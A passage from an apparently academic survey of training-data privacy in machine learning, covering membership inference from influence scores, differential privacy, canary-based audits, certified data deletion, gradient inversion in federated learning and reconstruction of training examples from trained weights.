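Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its earlier layers fixed, and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. This shortcut was 720 times faster than retraining whole networks, but it found only 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, while full retraining found 18,099. They conclude that most memorisation happens before the last layer.

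### Membership inference from self-influence

Cohen and Giryes computed self-influence for image classifiers with the stochastic series method. They found that the scores of training images clustered near zero, while those of other images were often extreme. Their attack therefore classifies an image as a member of the training set if its score falls within a set range and the model labels it correctly. They chose the range using images whose membership they already knew.

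They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on members and on non-members, for which guessing gives 0.5. The attack scored 0.990 with 100 CIFAR-10 training images and 0.777 with 25,000, where an attack that used only the model's outputs did slightly better, at 0.789. With 25,000 images, it recognised every member but also misclassified 45 per cent of non-members as members, so a positive result was weak evidence that any one image had been in the training set. On CIFAR-100, it scored 0.949, against 0.927 for the output-only attack.

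Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, retested the self-influence score on three other datasets, using the exact Hessian. The score was no better than the model's loss at identifying training examples, and little or no better than guessing. They ranked records by the score alone, without Cohen and Giryes's range or their check for a correct label, so the retest does not refute the original attack, but it does suggest that self-influence by itself reveals little about membership.

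### What the parameters add

Suri and colleagues also derived a stronger test and showed that, for models trained with stochastic gradient descent, the best possible test requires the model's parameters. Sablayrolles and colleagues had earlier concluded that an attacker who sees only a model's loss on a record can do as well as one who has the parameters. Their proof assumes that the probability of ending training with certain weights depends only on the training loss of those weights. Suri and colleagues show that this is not true of stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps of a fixed size on random batches.

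Their theorem assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum, that the weights have settled into random fluctuations around it, and that removing one record changes neither the curvature nor the lowest achievable loss. If there is no penalty on large weights, the score for a record z is

L(z)/(1 + μ) − (1/η) [(1/n)‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖² + 2 (H⁻¹∇R₀) · (H⁻¹∇L(z))]

Here η is the learning rate, μ is the momentum (the share of each step that carries over into the next), and R₀ is the total loss on all the other records divided by n. A higher score means z is more likely to be a member. The expression in square brackets compares the squared distances from the model's weights to the points where training with z and training without z would settle.

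In the dataset of 100 numbers, training on all the numbers gives θ = 4, and leaving out one of the 10s gives about 3.94. A model that ended at 3.99 is closer to 4, which is evidence that the 10 was included. With one parameter, an attacker could work out θ from the loss, but in a network with thousands of parameters, a single loss does not determine how far the model is from the parameters it would reach with or without the example.

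Suri and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about curvature and lowest loss is least plausible for outliers, which are often the records most at risk. The theorem does not quantify how much an attacker gains from seeing the parameters, so they turned the score into the Inverse Hessian Attack and measured the gain. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and then the share of members detected when 1 per cent of non-members are wrongly flagged as members. LiRA is a leading attack that compares the model with others trained with and without the record, 127 of them in this test.

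| Attack | Shopping records | Digits, odd or even | Clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.531, 1.0% | 0.500, 1.0% | 0.507, 1.0% |
| Self-influence | 0.531, 1.0% | 0.500, 1.0% | 0.507, 1.0% |
| LiRA | 0.644, 4.7% | 0.568, 2.8% | 0.578, 3.0% |
| Inverse Hessian Attack | 0.703, 13.7% | 0.542, 2.6% | 0.594, 4.1% |

The new attack was clearly ahead on the shopping records and close to LiRA on the images, without training any other models. But it needs access to every other record in the training data, which makes it more suitable for a developer auditing a model than for an outsider. On a smaller set of shopping records, its AUC was 0.791 with access to all the other records, 0.733 with 90 per cent of them, and 0.577 with 20 per cent. LiRA scored 0.743 on the same data. The extra access does not explain all of the new attack's advantage, because an attack that had the same access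 but used only the model's loss reached 0.737.

Computing time is the other obstacle. The networks in the table had at most 32 hidden units, and computing the exact Hessian for the shopping records took 43 minutes. With conjugate gradients, each record took 85 seconds. The results also depended on damping. On a four-layer network, increasing the damping from 0.2 to 0.5 raised the AUC from 0.691 to 0.768, still below LiRA's 0.843. Suri and colleagues have no way of choosing the damping before an audit.

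### Explanations that hand over training data

If a system explains its predictions by showing users the most influential training examples, an attacker can identify members of the training set without a statistical test. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) points out that the examples shown are certain to be members, so there are no false positives. In the paper's terms, a query reveals a training example if that example has the largest influence, positive or negative, on the prediction for that query. A training example is self-revealing if submitting it as a query returns the example itself.

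The model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates this. If the query is 10, the influence scores of the four examples are −18, −12, −6 and 36, so the system shows the 10. If the query is 1, the scores are 9, 6, 3 and −18, and the system shows the 10 again. It does the same for queries 2 and 3. The system exposes only the outlier, and a user can obtain it without knowing anything about it.

The paper analyses logistic regression and extends the approach to neural networks by considering only their last layer. The leak does not depend on the kind of model or the accuracy of the influence scores, because the system displays real training data either way. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, calls this a direct breach of the training data's privacy.

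### Near-duplicates hide memorisation

Even self-influence measured by retraining can underestimate a privacy risk. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, on questions and answers. Their data contained 1,000 unique records and another 100 records in five versions each, the original and four copies that each had one random token of the answer replaced. They trained 1,000 models on random halves of the data and measured how much each record changed the loss on every other record.

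They also gave the models each question and compared each model's answer with the original using BLEU, a measure of word overlap that is 1 for an exact match.

| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap with the original answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records, but the models reproduced them about five times as closely. Removing one version of a record has little effect because others usually remain. If there are five versions and each has a 50 per cent chance of being in the training data, the other four are all missing only one time in 16.

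As expected, models reproduce repeated text more closely, but the text's self-influence fell as this risk rose. Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at all the influences on a record, since a small gap between the largest and second largest is a sign of duplicates. They tested this on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Among those with above-median self-influence, they examined the photograph with the smallest gap. The most influential other image was a near-duplicate with an influence of 0.6681, almost equal to the photograph's self-influence of 0.6680.

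Usynin and colleagues report the opposite view, that leave-one-out influence is a good measure of memorisation because it ignores duplicates and so picks out rare examples. Both views can be right. Leave-one-out influence measures what one copy contributed, but someone worried about disclosure needs to know whether the model can reproduce the content at all.

### How differential privacy limits influence

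Differential privacy puts a limit on any single example's effect before training begins. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one example and any set of possible trained models,

(chance of a model in the set, with the example) ≤ e^ε × (chance without the example) + δ

and the same holds with "with" and "without" swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every training step.

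The definition directly limits Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, because "the model labels this example correctly" describes a set of possible models. It also limits every membership attack, whatever the attacker computes from the model. The table shows the limits when δ is negligible.

| ε | Highest chance of a correct label, if it is 10% without the example | Highest share of members detected, with 5% false accusations |
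|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 96% | 95% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Unlike an influence score, a differential privacy guarantee does not require a convex loss or converged training. But it is almost meaningless at ε = 10, and small values of ε usually reduce accuracy considerably. It is also weaker for groups of examples, since five near-copies of a text can together have as much effect as a single example could under 5ε. It covers only the trained model, so it does not protect training data that an explanation system displays.

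### Designing test examples for privacy audits

Differential privacy gives an upper limit on leakage, and an audit measures how much leakage an attack can find. Auditors insert chosen examples, called canaries, into the training data and test whether an attack can detect them. The traditional method trains hundreds or thousands of models, some with a particular canary and some without it. A newer method trains a single model, including each of many canaries with a probability of one half, and checks how well the attack separates the included canaries from the omitted ones. The canaries can interfere with one another, though. If two are similar, training on one lowers the loss on both, which makes it harder to tell whether the other was included.

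Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, use influence functions to reduce this interference. Their method, IBIS, works as follows:

1. Select the 10,000 training examples with the highest self-influence, and make the top one the first canary.
2. Add the example with the highest ratio of self-influence to the largest influence that any canary already chosen has on it. Repeat until there are 1,000.
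3. Adjust the canaries' pixels to widen the gap between their loss under a model trained without them and under one trained with them, while penalising canaries that have similar representations inside the network.

The table shows the share of included canaries that a simple loss-based attack on image classifiers detected at a 5 per cent false positive rate. The metagradient canaries come from *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which optimises them by differentiating through training.

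| Canaries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time to design, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBIS | 31% | 35% | 1.2 hours |
| Mislabelled images | 22% | 33% | almost none |
| Metagradient | 15% | not tested | 96 to 120 hours |
| Random images | 5% | 6% | none |

On CIFAR-10, IBIS measured twice as much leakage as metagradient canaries did, in about a hundredth of the time. Its advantage over mislabelling images was smaller, and on CIFAR-100 it was within the variation between runs. Influence functions explain only part of the gain, because strengthening the penalty on similar representations raised detection on CIFAR-10 from 11 to 31 per cent.

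An audit like this does not need accurate influence scores, because the scores only help to choose the canaries. The attack then measures leakage on an actual trained model, so poor scores would make the audit less sensitive but would not produce false evidence of leakage.

The gain disappeared for models trained with differential privacy. When the guaranteed limit was ε = 10, the audit's average lower bound on ε was 0.98 with IBIS canaries and 0.86 with metagradient canaries, a difference well within the noise. At ε = 1, the lower bounds were close to zero for all the canaries. Single-run audits also still detect less than traditional audits. One canary designed for repeated training was detectable 72 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, but the audit took 1,288 training runs.

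### Deletion by one Newton step

When someone asks a company to delete their data, the surest way to remove its effect on a model is to retrain without it. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) replaces retraining with an influence calculation and a formal guarantee. After removal, the probability that the model falls in any given set of models must be within a factor of e^ε of the probability after retraining without the example. This resembles differential privacy, but it is easier to satisfy because the company may change the model when a request arrives. A differentially private model meets the standard without any change.

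The removal itself is a single Newton step:

θ_new = θ̂ + H₋⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H₋ is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining data, and ∇L(z) includes the example's share of the penalty on large weights. The step is exact for any least-squares model, such as the four-number example, because the loss is quadratic. In logistic regression, a small error remains. Guo and colleagues measure it by the gradient of the remaining loss at the new parameters, which would be zero after perfect retraining, and prove that its length is at most

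4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

Here C is the largest gradient any example can have, γ caps how fast the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Doubling the data roughly halves this limit, and halving λ quadruples it.

Even a small error left after deletion can reveal that an example was in the training data. Suppose only the deleted example used a particular weight, and the penalty would otherwise hold that weight at exactly zero. If deletion leaves it at 0.001, anyone who sees the weight can tell that the example was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term, b · θ, to the loss during the original training. This shifts all the weights by random amounts large enough to hide the remaining error. The upper bounds on the error add up over successive deletions, and when their total exceeds what the noise can hide, the company has to retrain the model.

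For a classifier of scene photographs, the noise and the stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent, but allowed more than 10,000 deletions before the model needed retraining. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for a full retraining. Unusual examples used up more of the allowance. Among handwritten 3s and 8s, the oddly shaped digits required the largest changes to the parameters.

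The proof requires a convex loss with a penalty on large weights, and Guo and colleagues say that their method cannot support other models. Convexity may not be enough when a model has many parameters. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that one Newton step is then insufficient to remove even a single example, because the amount of noise needed to hide the error damages the rest of the model. Taking two steps requires far less noise.

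### Deletion from deep networks

Guo and colleagues apply their method to deep networks by deleting examples only from the last layer. This is sound if the earlier layers learned from public data, as they did for the scene photographs. If the earlier layers learned from private data, they must be trained with differential privacy, and the total ε is the sum of the values for training and deletion. On photographs of house numbers, this combination reached 71.2 per cent accuracy at an ε of about 0.1, while a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7 per cent.

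More recent methods also focus on the end of the network. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) adds noise to the loss and then applies the Newton step to the final linear layer. *IMU* (2025) computes influence only at the classifier level, to save computation and because influence estimates for whole networks often fail to predict the results of retraining. But Feldman and Zhang found almost no memorisation in the last layer. If the earlier layers were trained on the deleted example without differential privacy, correcting only the last layer probably won't remove most of what the network memorised.

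*Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) states the usual goal of unlearning, which is a model as similar as possible to one retrained without the deleted data. In deep networks, influence functions instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the finished model changes when the example is unlearned from it. In Bae and colleagues' tests, the result was often far from that of retraining. Even if the influence formula is applied to the whole network, the model may therefore do worse on a deleted example and still contain traces that a membership attack can detect.

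Near-duplicates limit what even perfect deletion can achieve. Retraining without one version of a text removes that version's contribution, but in Meeus and colleagues' experiment the other versions would usually have remained. A company could therefore meet the formal guarantee for the record it was asked to delete while its model still reproduced much of the content.

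## Tracing reconstructed data back to its source

Private examples can leak while a model is still training. In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their records. In each round, a central server sends the current weights θ to the clients. Each client computes the gradient of the loss on its own data and sends back only that gradient. The server then averages the gradients and updates the weights. According to *SPEAR++* (2025), a paper on attacks against federated learning, this method suits organisations that can't collect data in one place because of privacy laws or data-sharing policies.

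### Inverting a shared gradient

Data kept local can still leak through the gradients a client sends, because each gradient depends on the example used to compute it. In the four-number example, the gradient for a value z is θ − z, so if the server sends θ = 4 and a client returns a gradient of −6, the client's value must be 10.

A deep network rarely allows such a direct calculation, so the attacker searches instead. Gradient inversion looks for an input x that minimises the inversion loss

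‖∇θL(x, θ) − g‖²

where g is the shared gradient. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a random input, such as an image of pure noise.
2. Compute the gradient that the model would have on this input.
3. Adjust the input to bring its gradient closer to g.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gradients match as closely as possible.

Zhu and colleagues introduced this attack in 2019. A later version by Geiping and colleagues compares only the directions of the two gradients. The server can run either version while following the training protocol exactly. Researchers call such a server "honest but curious".

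Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) apply influence functions to this attack in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*. They trace the reconstructed example back to the private gradient g₀, and so to the single private example x₀ that produced it. Unlike in ordinary data attribution, the source is already known, so they ask how far the reconstruction would move if the client added a little noise δ to g₀ before sending it.

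### Deriving the inversion influence function

Running the attack again for every possible δ would be slow, and the search might stop at a poor solution. The inversion influence function (I²F) replaces the search with a calculation. It assumes that for any gradient, exactly one input minimises the inversion loss, and that the attacker finds it. Given the exact gradient g₀, this attacker recovers x₀ exactly, so only the noise protects x₀.

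Let J be the mixed derivative ∇x∇θL at x₀, with a row for each input feature and a column for each parameter. This is the transpose of the matrix that Koh and Liang use for changes to a training input. At the reconstructed input, the inversion loss has zero slope with respect to x. Leaving out a factor of 2, this means

J(x) [∇θL(x, θ) − g] = 0

If the shared gradient is g₀ + δ, the reconstruction moves from x₀ to x₀ + Δ. To first order, the gradient at the new input is g₀ + JᵀΔ, so the bracket becomes JᵀΔ − δ. J also changes a little as x moves, but that change multiplies a bracket that is already small, so we can ignore it. This leaves

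J (JᵀΔ − δ) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ (JJᵀ)⁻¹Jδ

The recovery error, which is the distance between the true and reconstructed examples, is then approximately

‖(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jδ‖

This is I²F. As in the classical derivation, the implicit function theorem makes the argument rigorous for very small changes if the loss is smooth and JJᵀ is invertible. JJᵀ replaces the Hessian in the classical formula. Up to a constant factor, it is also the Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian of the inversion problem, which is exact at x₀ because the two gradients match there.

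In the four-number example, J is −1. Noise of 0.1 changes the client's gradient from −6 to −5.9, so the server reconstructs 9.9 instead of 10. The formula predicts the same shift of −0.1.

### Computing the error and a lower bound

For an image with 784 pixels and a network with a million parameters, J has 784 million entries. Nobody needs to write it out. To get Jδ, a program takes the dot product of the example's gradient with δ, which is a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the input. This takes about twice as much work as computing a gradient. To apply the inverse, Zhang and colleagues solve a least-squares problem, finding the b that minimises

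½‖δ − Jᵀb‖²

The solution is b = (JJᵀ)⁻¹Jδ, and each step of gradient descent towards it needs only two Jacobian-vector products.

They also give a lower bound that avoids the inverse altogether:

recovery error ≥ ‖Jδ‖ / λmax(JJᵀ)

λmax is the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. Power iteration finds it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by JJᵀ and rescaling the result, until the vector's growth rate settles. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 photographs, this took at most 5 seconds, while the attack took about 150. On larger models, the attack took more than 500 times as long as computing the bound.

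Suppose an example has two features, A and B, and J has 2 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One parameter's gradient changes by 2 for each unit of A, and another's changes by 0.1 for each unit of B. The eigenvalues λ of JJᵀ are 4 and 0.01. The table shows what happens when the client adds noise of size 0.1 to one of the two gradient entries.

| Noise added to the gradient entry for | λ | Recovery error (I²F) | Squared error | Lower bound on the error |
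|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0025 |

The attacker interprets noise of 0.1 as a change of 0.05 in A but a change of 1.0 in B. The squared error is the squared size of the noise divided by λ. Zhang and colleagues write at one point that I²F itself equals 1/λ for noise along an eigenvector. For noise of length 1, the error is actually 1/√λ, and the squared error, which they plot, is 1/λ.

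The bound is exact for A and 400 times too low for B. It also ranks the two in the wrong order, giving the larger value to noise in A's entry. A client can therefore use it as a cautious estimate of how well an attack might work, but not to decide where to add noise.

If the client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every entry, the expected squared error is s² times the sum of 1/λ over all the eigenvalues. With s = 0.1, this is 0.01 × (0.25 + 100), or about 1.0. Nearly all of this error comes from B, and the attacker still recovers A to within about 0.05. Part of the example can therefore be almost completely exposed even when the total error is large.

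All of this applies to small amounts of noise. For larger amounts, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at least

‖Jδ‖ / (μ_L‖J‖ + 2μ_J‖g₀ + δ‖)

where μ_L and μ_J limit how fast the gradient and J can change with the input. As the noise grows, this bound levels off instead of rising forever. The proof assumes that some input reproduces the noisy gradient exactly, which is unlikely when there are many more parameters than features. A slightly weaker bound survives without that assumption, because the closest match is never further from the noisy gradient than g₀ is.

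### Tests on images and text

Zhang and colleagues compared the bound with the errors of real attacks. For a ResNet18 on handwritten digits, the bound was close to the measured error or somewhat below it. On CIFAR-10, the attacks did worse than the bound predicted, so stronger attacks may be possible. The bound matched the measured error better for a linear model than for the ResNet18, as expected from a first-order approximation.

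For a ResNet152 on ImageNet photographs, the researchers replaced pixel error with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. One reconstruction showed a dog's head slightly to the left of its true position, which produces a large pixel error even though the dog is easy to recognise. Photographs with a low bound generally had better reconstructions. An owl and a beagle were recognisable, but a German shepherd and a panda were not. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, the researchers tried to reconstruct 70 sentences from Wikipedia and found that those with a higher bound shared less wording with their reconstructions.

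These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers varied the amount of noise. More noise raises both ‖Jδ‖ and the recovery error, so almost any measure that grows with the noise would correlate with the error.

A test with a fixed amount of noise is more convincing. On LeNet, a small convolutional network, Zhang and colleagues added noise of the same size along four directions, with eigenvalues ranging from around 0.01 to 1 or more. For digits, the squared error followed 1/λ closely. For CIFAR-10, it was higher than predicted, but 1/λ still worked as a lower bound. They repeated the comparison on a ResNet18, but the paper's text and image captions are inconsistent about which directions gave more protection.

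### Noise direction, unequal protection and starting weights

Zhang and colleagues conclude that clients should choose the direction of the noise instead of adding the same amount in every direction. If a network has 78,400 parameters and an image has 784 pixels, only about 1 per cent of the usual random noise, measured by squared length, affects the reconstruction to first order. The rest can still interfere with training.

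However, adding noise in the directions that produce the largest error does not always protect the most sensitive information. In the two-feature example, adding noise only to B's entry gives an error of 1.0, but the attacker still recovers A exactly. If A were a diagnosis and B an unimportant measurement, the client would have left the diagnosis exposed.

J also differs between examples, so the same noise protects some of them better than others. Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 to the gradients of a trained LeNet. The average error suggested reasonable protection, but the 5s and 8s were still recognisable by their outlines, while the 7s and 9s had turned into noise. On CIFAR-10, horses and ships were easier to reconstruct than other classes. A client knows its own example, so it can calculate the bound and check how well that example is protected before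 sending anything.

They also suggest that easily reconstructed examples may be useful for data poisoning, because J limits how much a small change to an example can affect the loss on others. But a high limit does not show that the actual effect is large.

The starting weights also affected leakage. On LeNet, weights drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 leaked the most, followed by weights from a normal distribution. Kaiming and Xavier initialisation, two standard methods that scale the starting weights to the size of each layer, leaked less. The comparison used only ten examples, with three attacks on each. Zhang and colleagues used the uniform weights in their other LeNet attacks to make those attacks stronger, so an untrained network with ordinary starting weights would probably leak less than their results suggest. The bound tended to rise during training, although at almost every stage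 some examples still had a low value.

### Where the assumptions fail

In deep networks, JJᵀ often has eigenvalues so close to zero that its inverse is unusable. Zhang and colleagues therefore add damping and compute ‖(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹Jδ‖. They tuned ε to get the best linear fit between the estimate and the measured errors, so a good fit is partly due to the tuning. On LeNet, values of ε from 1 to 10 worked and 0.1 did not.

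Damping this strong reverses the formula's ranking in the two-feature example. With ε = 1, the predicted error falls from 0.05 to 0.04 for noise in A's entry and from 1.0 to 0.0099 for noise in B's, so adding noise to A's entry now appears to be the better choice. When ε is much larger than the eigenvalues, the estimate is roughly ‖Jδ‖/ε, which is proportional to the lower bound. This may explain why the two agreed so well in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues recommend the bound in practice because it needs no tuning.

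Batches of examples also break the assumption of a unique solution. If a client averages the gradients of the values 1 and 10 at θ = 4, it sends (3 − 6)/2 = −1.5. The server can deduce that the values sum to 11, but it can't tell 1 and 10 from 5 and 6. A network with many parameters gives the attacker more equations, but also more unknowns for every example in the batch. Zhang and colleagues analyse only single examples, and justify this by citing an attack in which the server alters the final layer so that one example dominates the average. An honest-but-curious server would not make that change.

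Even for one example, the perfect attacker may be impossible. If a model fits an example perfectly, the gradient is zero, and the attacker learns only that the model fits it, because many other inputs would produce the same gradient. Zhang and colleagues defend assuming a perfect attacker as a worst case, since the true example always minimises the inversion loss for an exact gradient. They acknowledge that I²F can be inaccurate when the loss is far from convex, as influence functions for trained models can be.

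The analysis may be too optimistic about privacy. Zhang and colleagues argue that it also covers attackers with prior knowledge, as long as the true example fits that knowledge. This is right for an exact gradient, but prior knowledge can also remove the effect of noise. If the attacker knows that A is a whole number, rounding eliminates an error of 0.05, and the actual error falls below the claimed lower bound. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly uses image generators to supply knowledge of what images look like when gradients are noisy. In its analysis, more noise still leads to a larger error.

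Later theoretical work takes other approaches. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) cites I²F as an analytical tool and extends direct calculation of the private input to convolutional layers. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) describes a lower bound for two-layer networks when the client withholds a share p of the gradient's entries. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − p), so withholding 90 per cent raises it tenfold.

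### Images that resist inversion

Whether such attacks work in practice affects real projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might let someone reconstruct private information, and the project went no further. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and tests how well the attack works on modern image models. The tests made the attacker's task easy by mostly using one image at a time, revealing the labels, and turning off dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network.

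| Model | Setting | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | ImageNet, one image | Coarse structure and colours |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, two images | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet, one image | Traces of overall colour |
| ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T | ImageNet, one image | Almost entirely noise |
| Swin-T, SwinV2-T | Adapted to small CIFAR-10 images | Accurate |
| Three object detectors | One image, normal training | Noise or weak overall colour |
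| YOLOv8-nano (one of the detectors) | One image, fixed normalisation | Faint but visible structure |

Small design choices greatly affected how vulnerable a network was to inversion. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. During normal training, the scale depends on the client's input, which makes inversion harder. YOLOv8-nano and one version of ResNet18 became vulnerable when the scales were fixed. Another version of ResNet18, which differs only in the order of operations within each block, was vulnerable even during normal training.

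One of their experiments bears directly on the perfect-attacker assumption. They started the attack from copies of the true image with different amounts of noise added. On Swin-T, adapted for small images, every starting point led to an accurate reconstruction. On ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the reconstruction was only as accurate as the starting point. This suggests that many inputs match the gradient about equally well, so that even a better search would not find the true image.

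Valadi and colleagues used one target image per setting and excluded attacks that rely on trained image generators or similar knowledge. They cite one such attack, GradViT, which reconstructed full-size images from vision transformers. They also warn that small networks for low-resolution medical images resemble the designs they found vulnerable. Their results therefore suggest that simple gradient matching works poorly against large modern models, but do not show that federated learning is safe for hospitals.

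### Recovering text from an average of many clients

Text offers the attacker a different advantage. A guessed sentence is either right or wrong, so the attacker can test it. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, show that even a participating client can recover other clients' sentences, although it sees only the combined update. The attack works as follows:

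1. Work out the average gradient from two successive versions of the weights, and subtract the attacker's own contribution.
2. Find which tokens the other clients used. In many models, only the tokens in the training text have a non-zero gradient in the input layer.
3. Build candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the gradient and by how natural each sentence sounds to the model.
4. Compute each candidate's own gradient and keep the candidate only if its parts appear in the average at a consistent strength.
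5. Subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences and search the remainder again.

In one test on Pythia-160M, four clients contributed 32 movie-review sentences each. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly on the first pass and 100 after repeated subtraction. The best earlier method, DAGER, fails when the number of tokens approaches the width of the model's internal representations. The new attack recovered up to 80.2 per cent of sentences from averages with as many as four times that number of tokens.

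Steps 4 and 5 trace data to its source in a way that I²F does not, by testing whether a reconstructed sentence contributed to the gradient and estimating how much. They do not identify the client who supplied the sentence. The paper reports 100 per cent precision for this test in its main results, but with longer emails, only 80 per cent of the accepted sentences were correct at 64 tokens and 67 per cent at 96.

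The attack works fully only on models in which each block's two main parts run in parallel, and it fails when the average covers too many tokens. Gaussian noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested, while limiting the size of the gradients had no effect. Because this test counted only exact sentences, the noisy gradients may still have revealed parts of the text. None of the earlier methods in the comparison, including DAGER and *SOMP* (2026), recovered an exact sentence, even from small averages. Those methods were designed for a server that sees each client's gradient separately, so the comparison may understate what they can do.

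### Rebuilding a missing example from predictions

An attacker may be able to reconstruct an example without seeing any gradients. In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) compare the predictions on a query Q of models trained with an example and models trained without it. Like the distributional influence of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, leave-one-out distinguishability (LOOD) is a distance between two distributions, in this case the two sets of predictions. If the distance is the difference between their means, LOOD is the influence that leave-one-out retraining measures. To measure leakage, Ye and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also accounts for the spread of the predictions.

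Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, which predicts the answer to a query from its similarity to the training examples, makes it possible to calculate leave-one-out distinguishability (LOOD) without retraining. Very wide networks with random weights behave like Gaussian processes, and the mean and variance of a Gaussian process's predictions have exact formulas. In one comparison, calculating LOOD this way took 40 minutes on a graphics processor, while retraining the networks took 100 hours. For fully connected networks, the mean version of LOOD also predicted the effect of leave-one-out retraining better than Koh and Liang's influence functions did.

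The attacker reconstructs the missing example by searching for the query with the highest LOOD. Suppose the only training example has input 3 and label 1, the labels have a noise variance of 0.1, and similarity falls with distance d as e^(−d²/2). Without the example, the Gaussian process predicts 0 everywhere. With it, the mean prediction is 0.91 at 3, 0.55 at 4 and 0.12 at 5. An attacker who starts at 5 and moves in the direction that increases the difference between the two predictions arrives at 3, the missing input.

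Ye and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the similarity function, LOOD has zero slope at the missing example. This doesn't guarantee a maximum, but in their experiments the missing example usually was one. They ran the search for 500 randomly chosen missing images from CIFAR-10's photographs of cars and planes. It generally produced a picture that closely resembled the missing one, sometimes even when it stopped at a query with a much lower LOOD. They judged the resemblance partly by eye, because standard measures of image similarity did not reflect it. The search also worked for groups of three missing images, though not every run recovered all three.

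The attacker needs to know the distribution of predictions both with and without the missing example, which in practice usually means having all the other training data. Few real attackers have this, so the method is more useful for finding which examples a model exposes. The reconstructions also came from Gaussian processes, not trained networks. In ordinary networks, membership inference worked best for queries close to the missing image, but not always at the image itself. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) presents a related attack on kernel methods, which also predict from similarity to the training data.

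### Rebuilding examples from trained weights

The finished weights can also contain enough information to reconstruct some training examples. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, rely on a theorem about classifiers with two classes. If such a network has a suitable form and trains for long enough, the direction of its weights approaches a solution of

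θ = λ₁y₁∇θΦ(θ, x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇θΦ(θ, xₙ)

Here Φ is the network's output, each label y is +1 or −1, and each λ is zero or positive. The network's weights are a weighted sum of output gradients, one for each training example. Only examples on the margin, those closest to the boundary between the classes, can have a λ above zero. The others add nothing to the sum, so this method can't recover them.

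The attacker knows θ and searches for inputs and values of λ that make the two sides equal. Haim and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 500 images. Some networks classified digits as odd or even, and others classified CIFAR-10 photographs as animals or vehicles. They ran the search 100 times, with 1,000 candidate images per run, and recovered dozens of training images that were slightly noisy but clearly recognisable. They identified the successes by comparing the candidates with the real training images, which an attacker could not do.

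The equation can have many wrong solutions. For a linear classifier, ∇θΦ is the input x. The weights (1, 0) could come from the examples (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with opposite labels and λ = ½ for each. But (1, 5) and (−1, 5) produce the same weights, and so does any other shared value of the second feature.

In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove that neural networks have the same problem. One can often split a training example into two different ones, or merge two into one, without affecting how well the equation holds. If the training data do not vary in every direction, some alternative datasets lie arbitrarily far from the real one. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 artificial points and started the search at different distances from the origin. Every search satisfied the equation about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the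 starting distance moved away from that of the real data.

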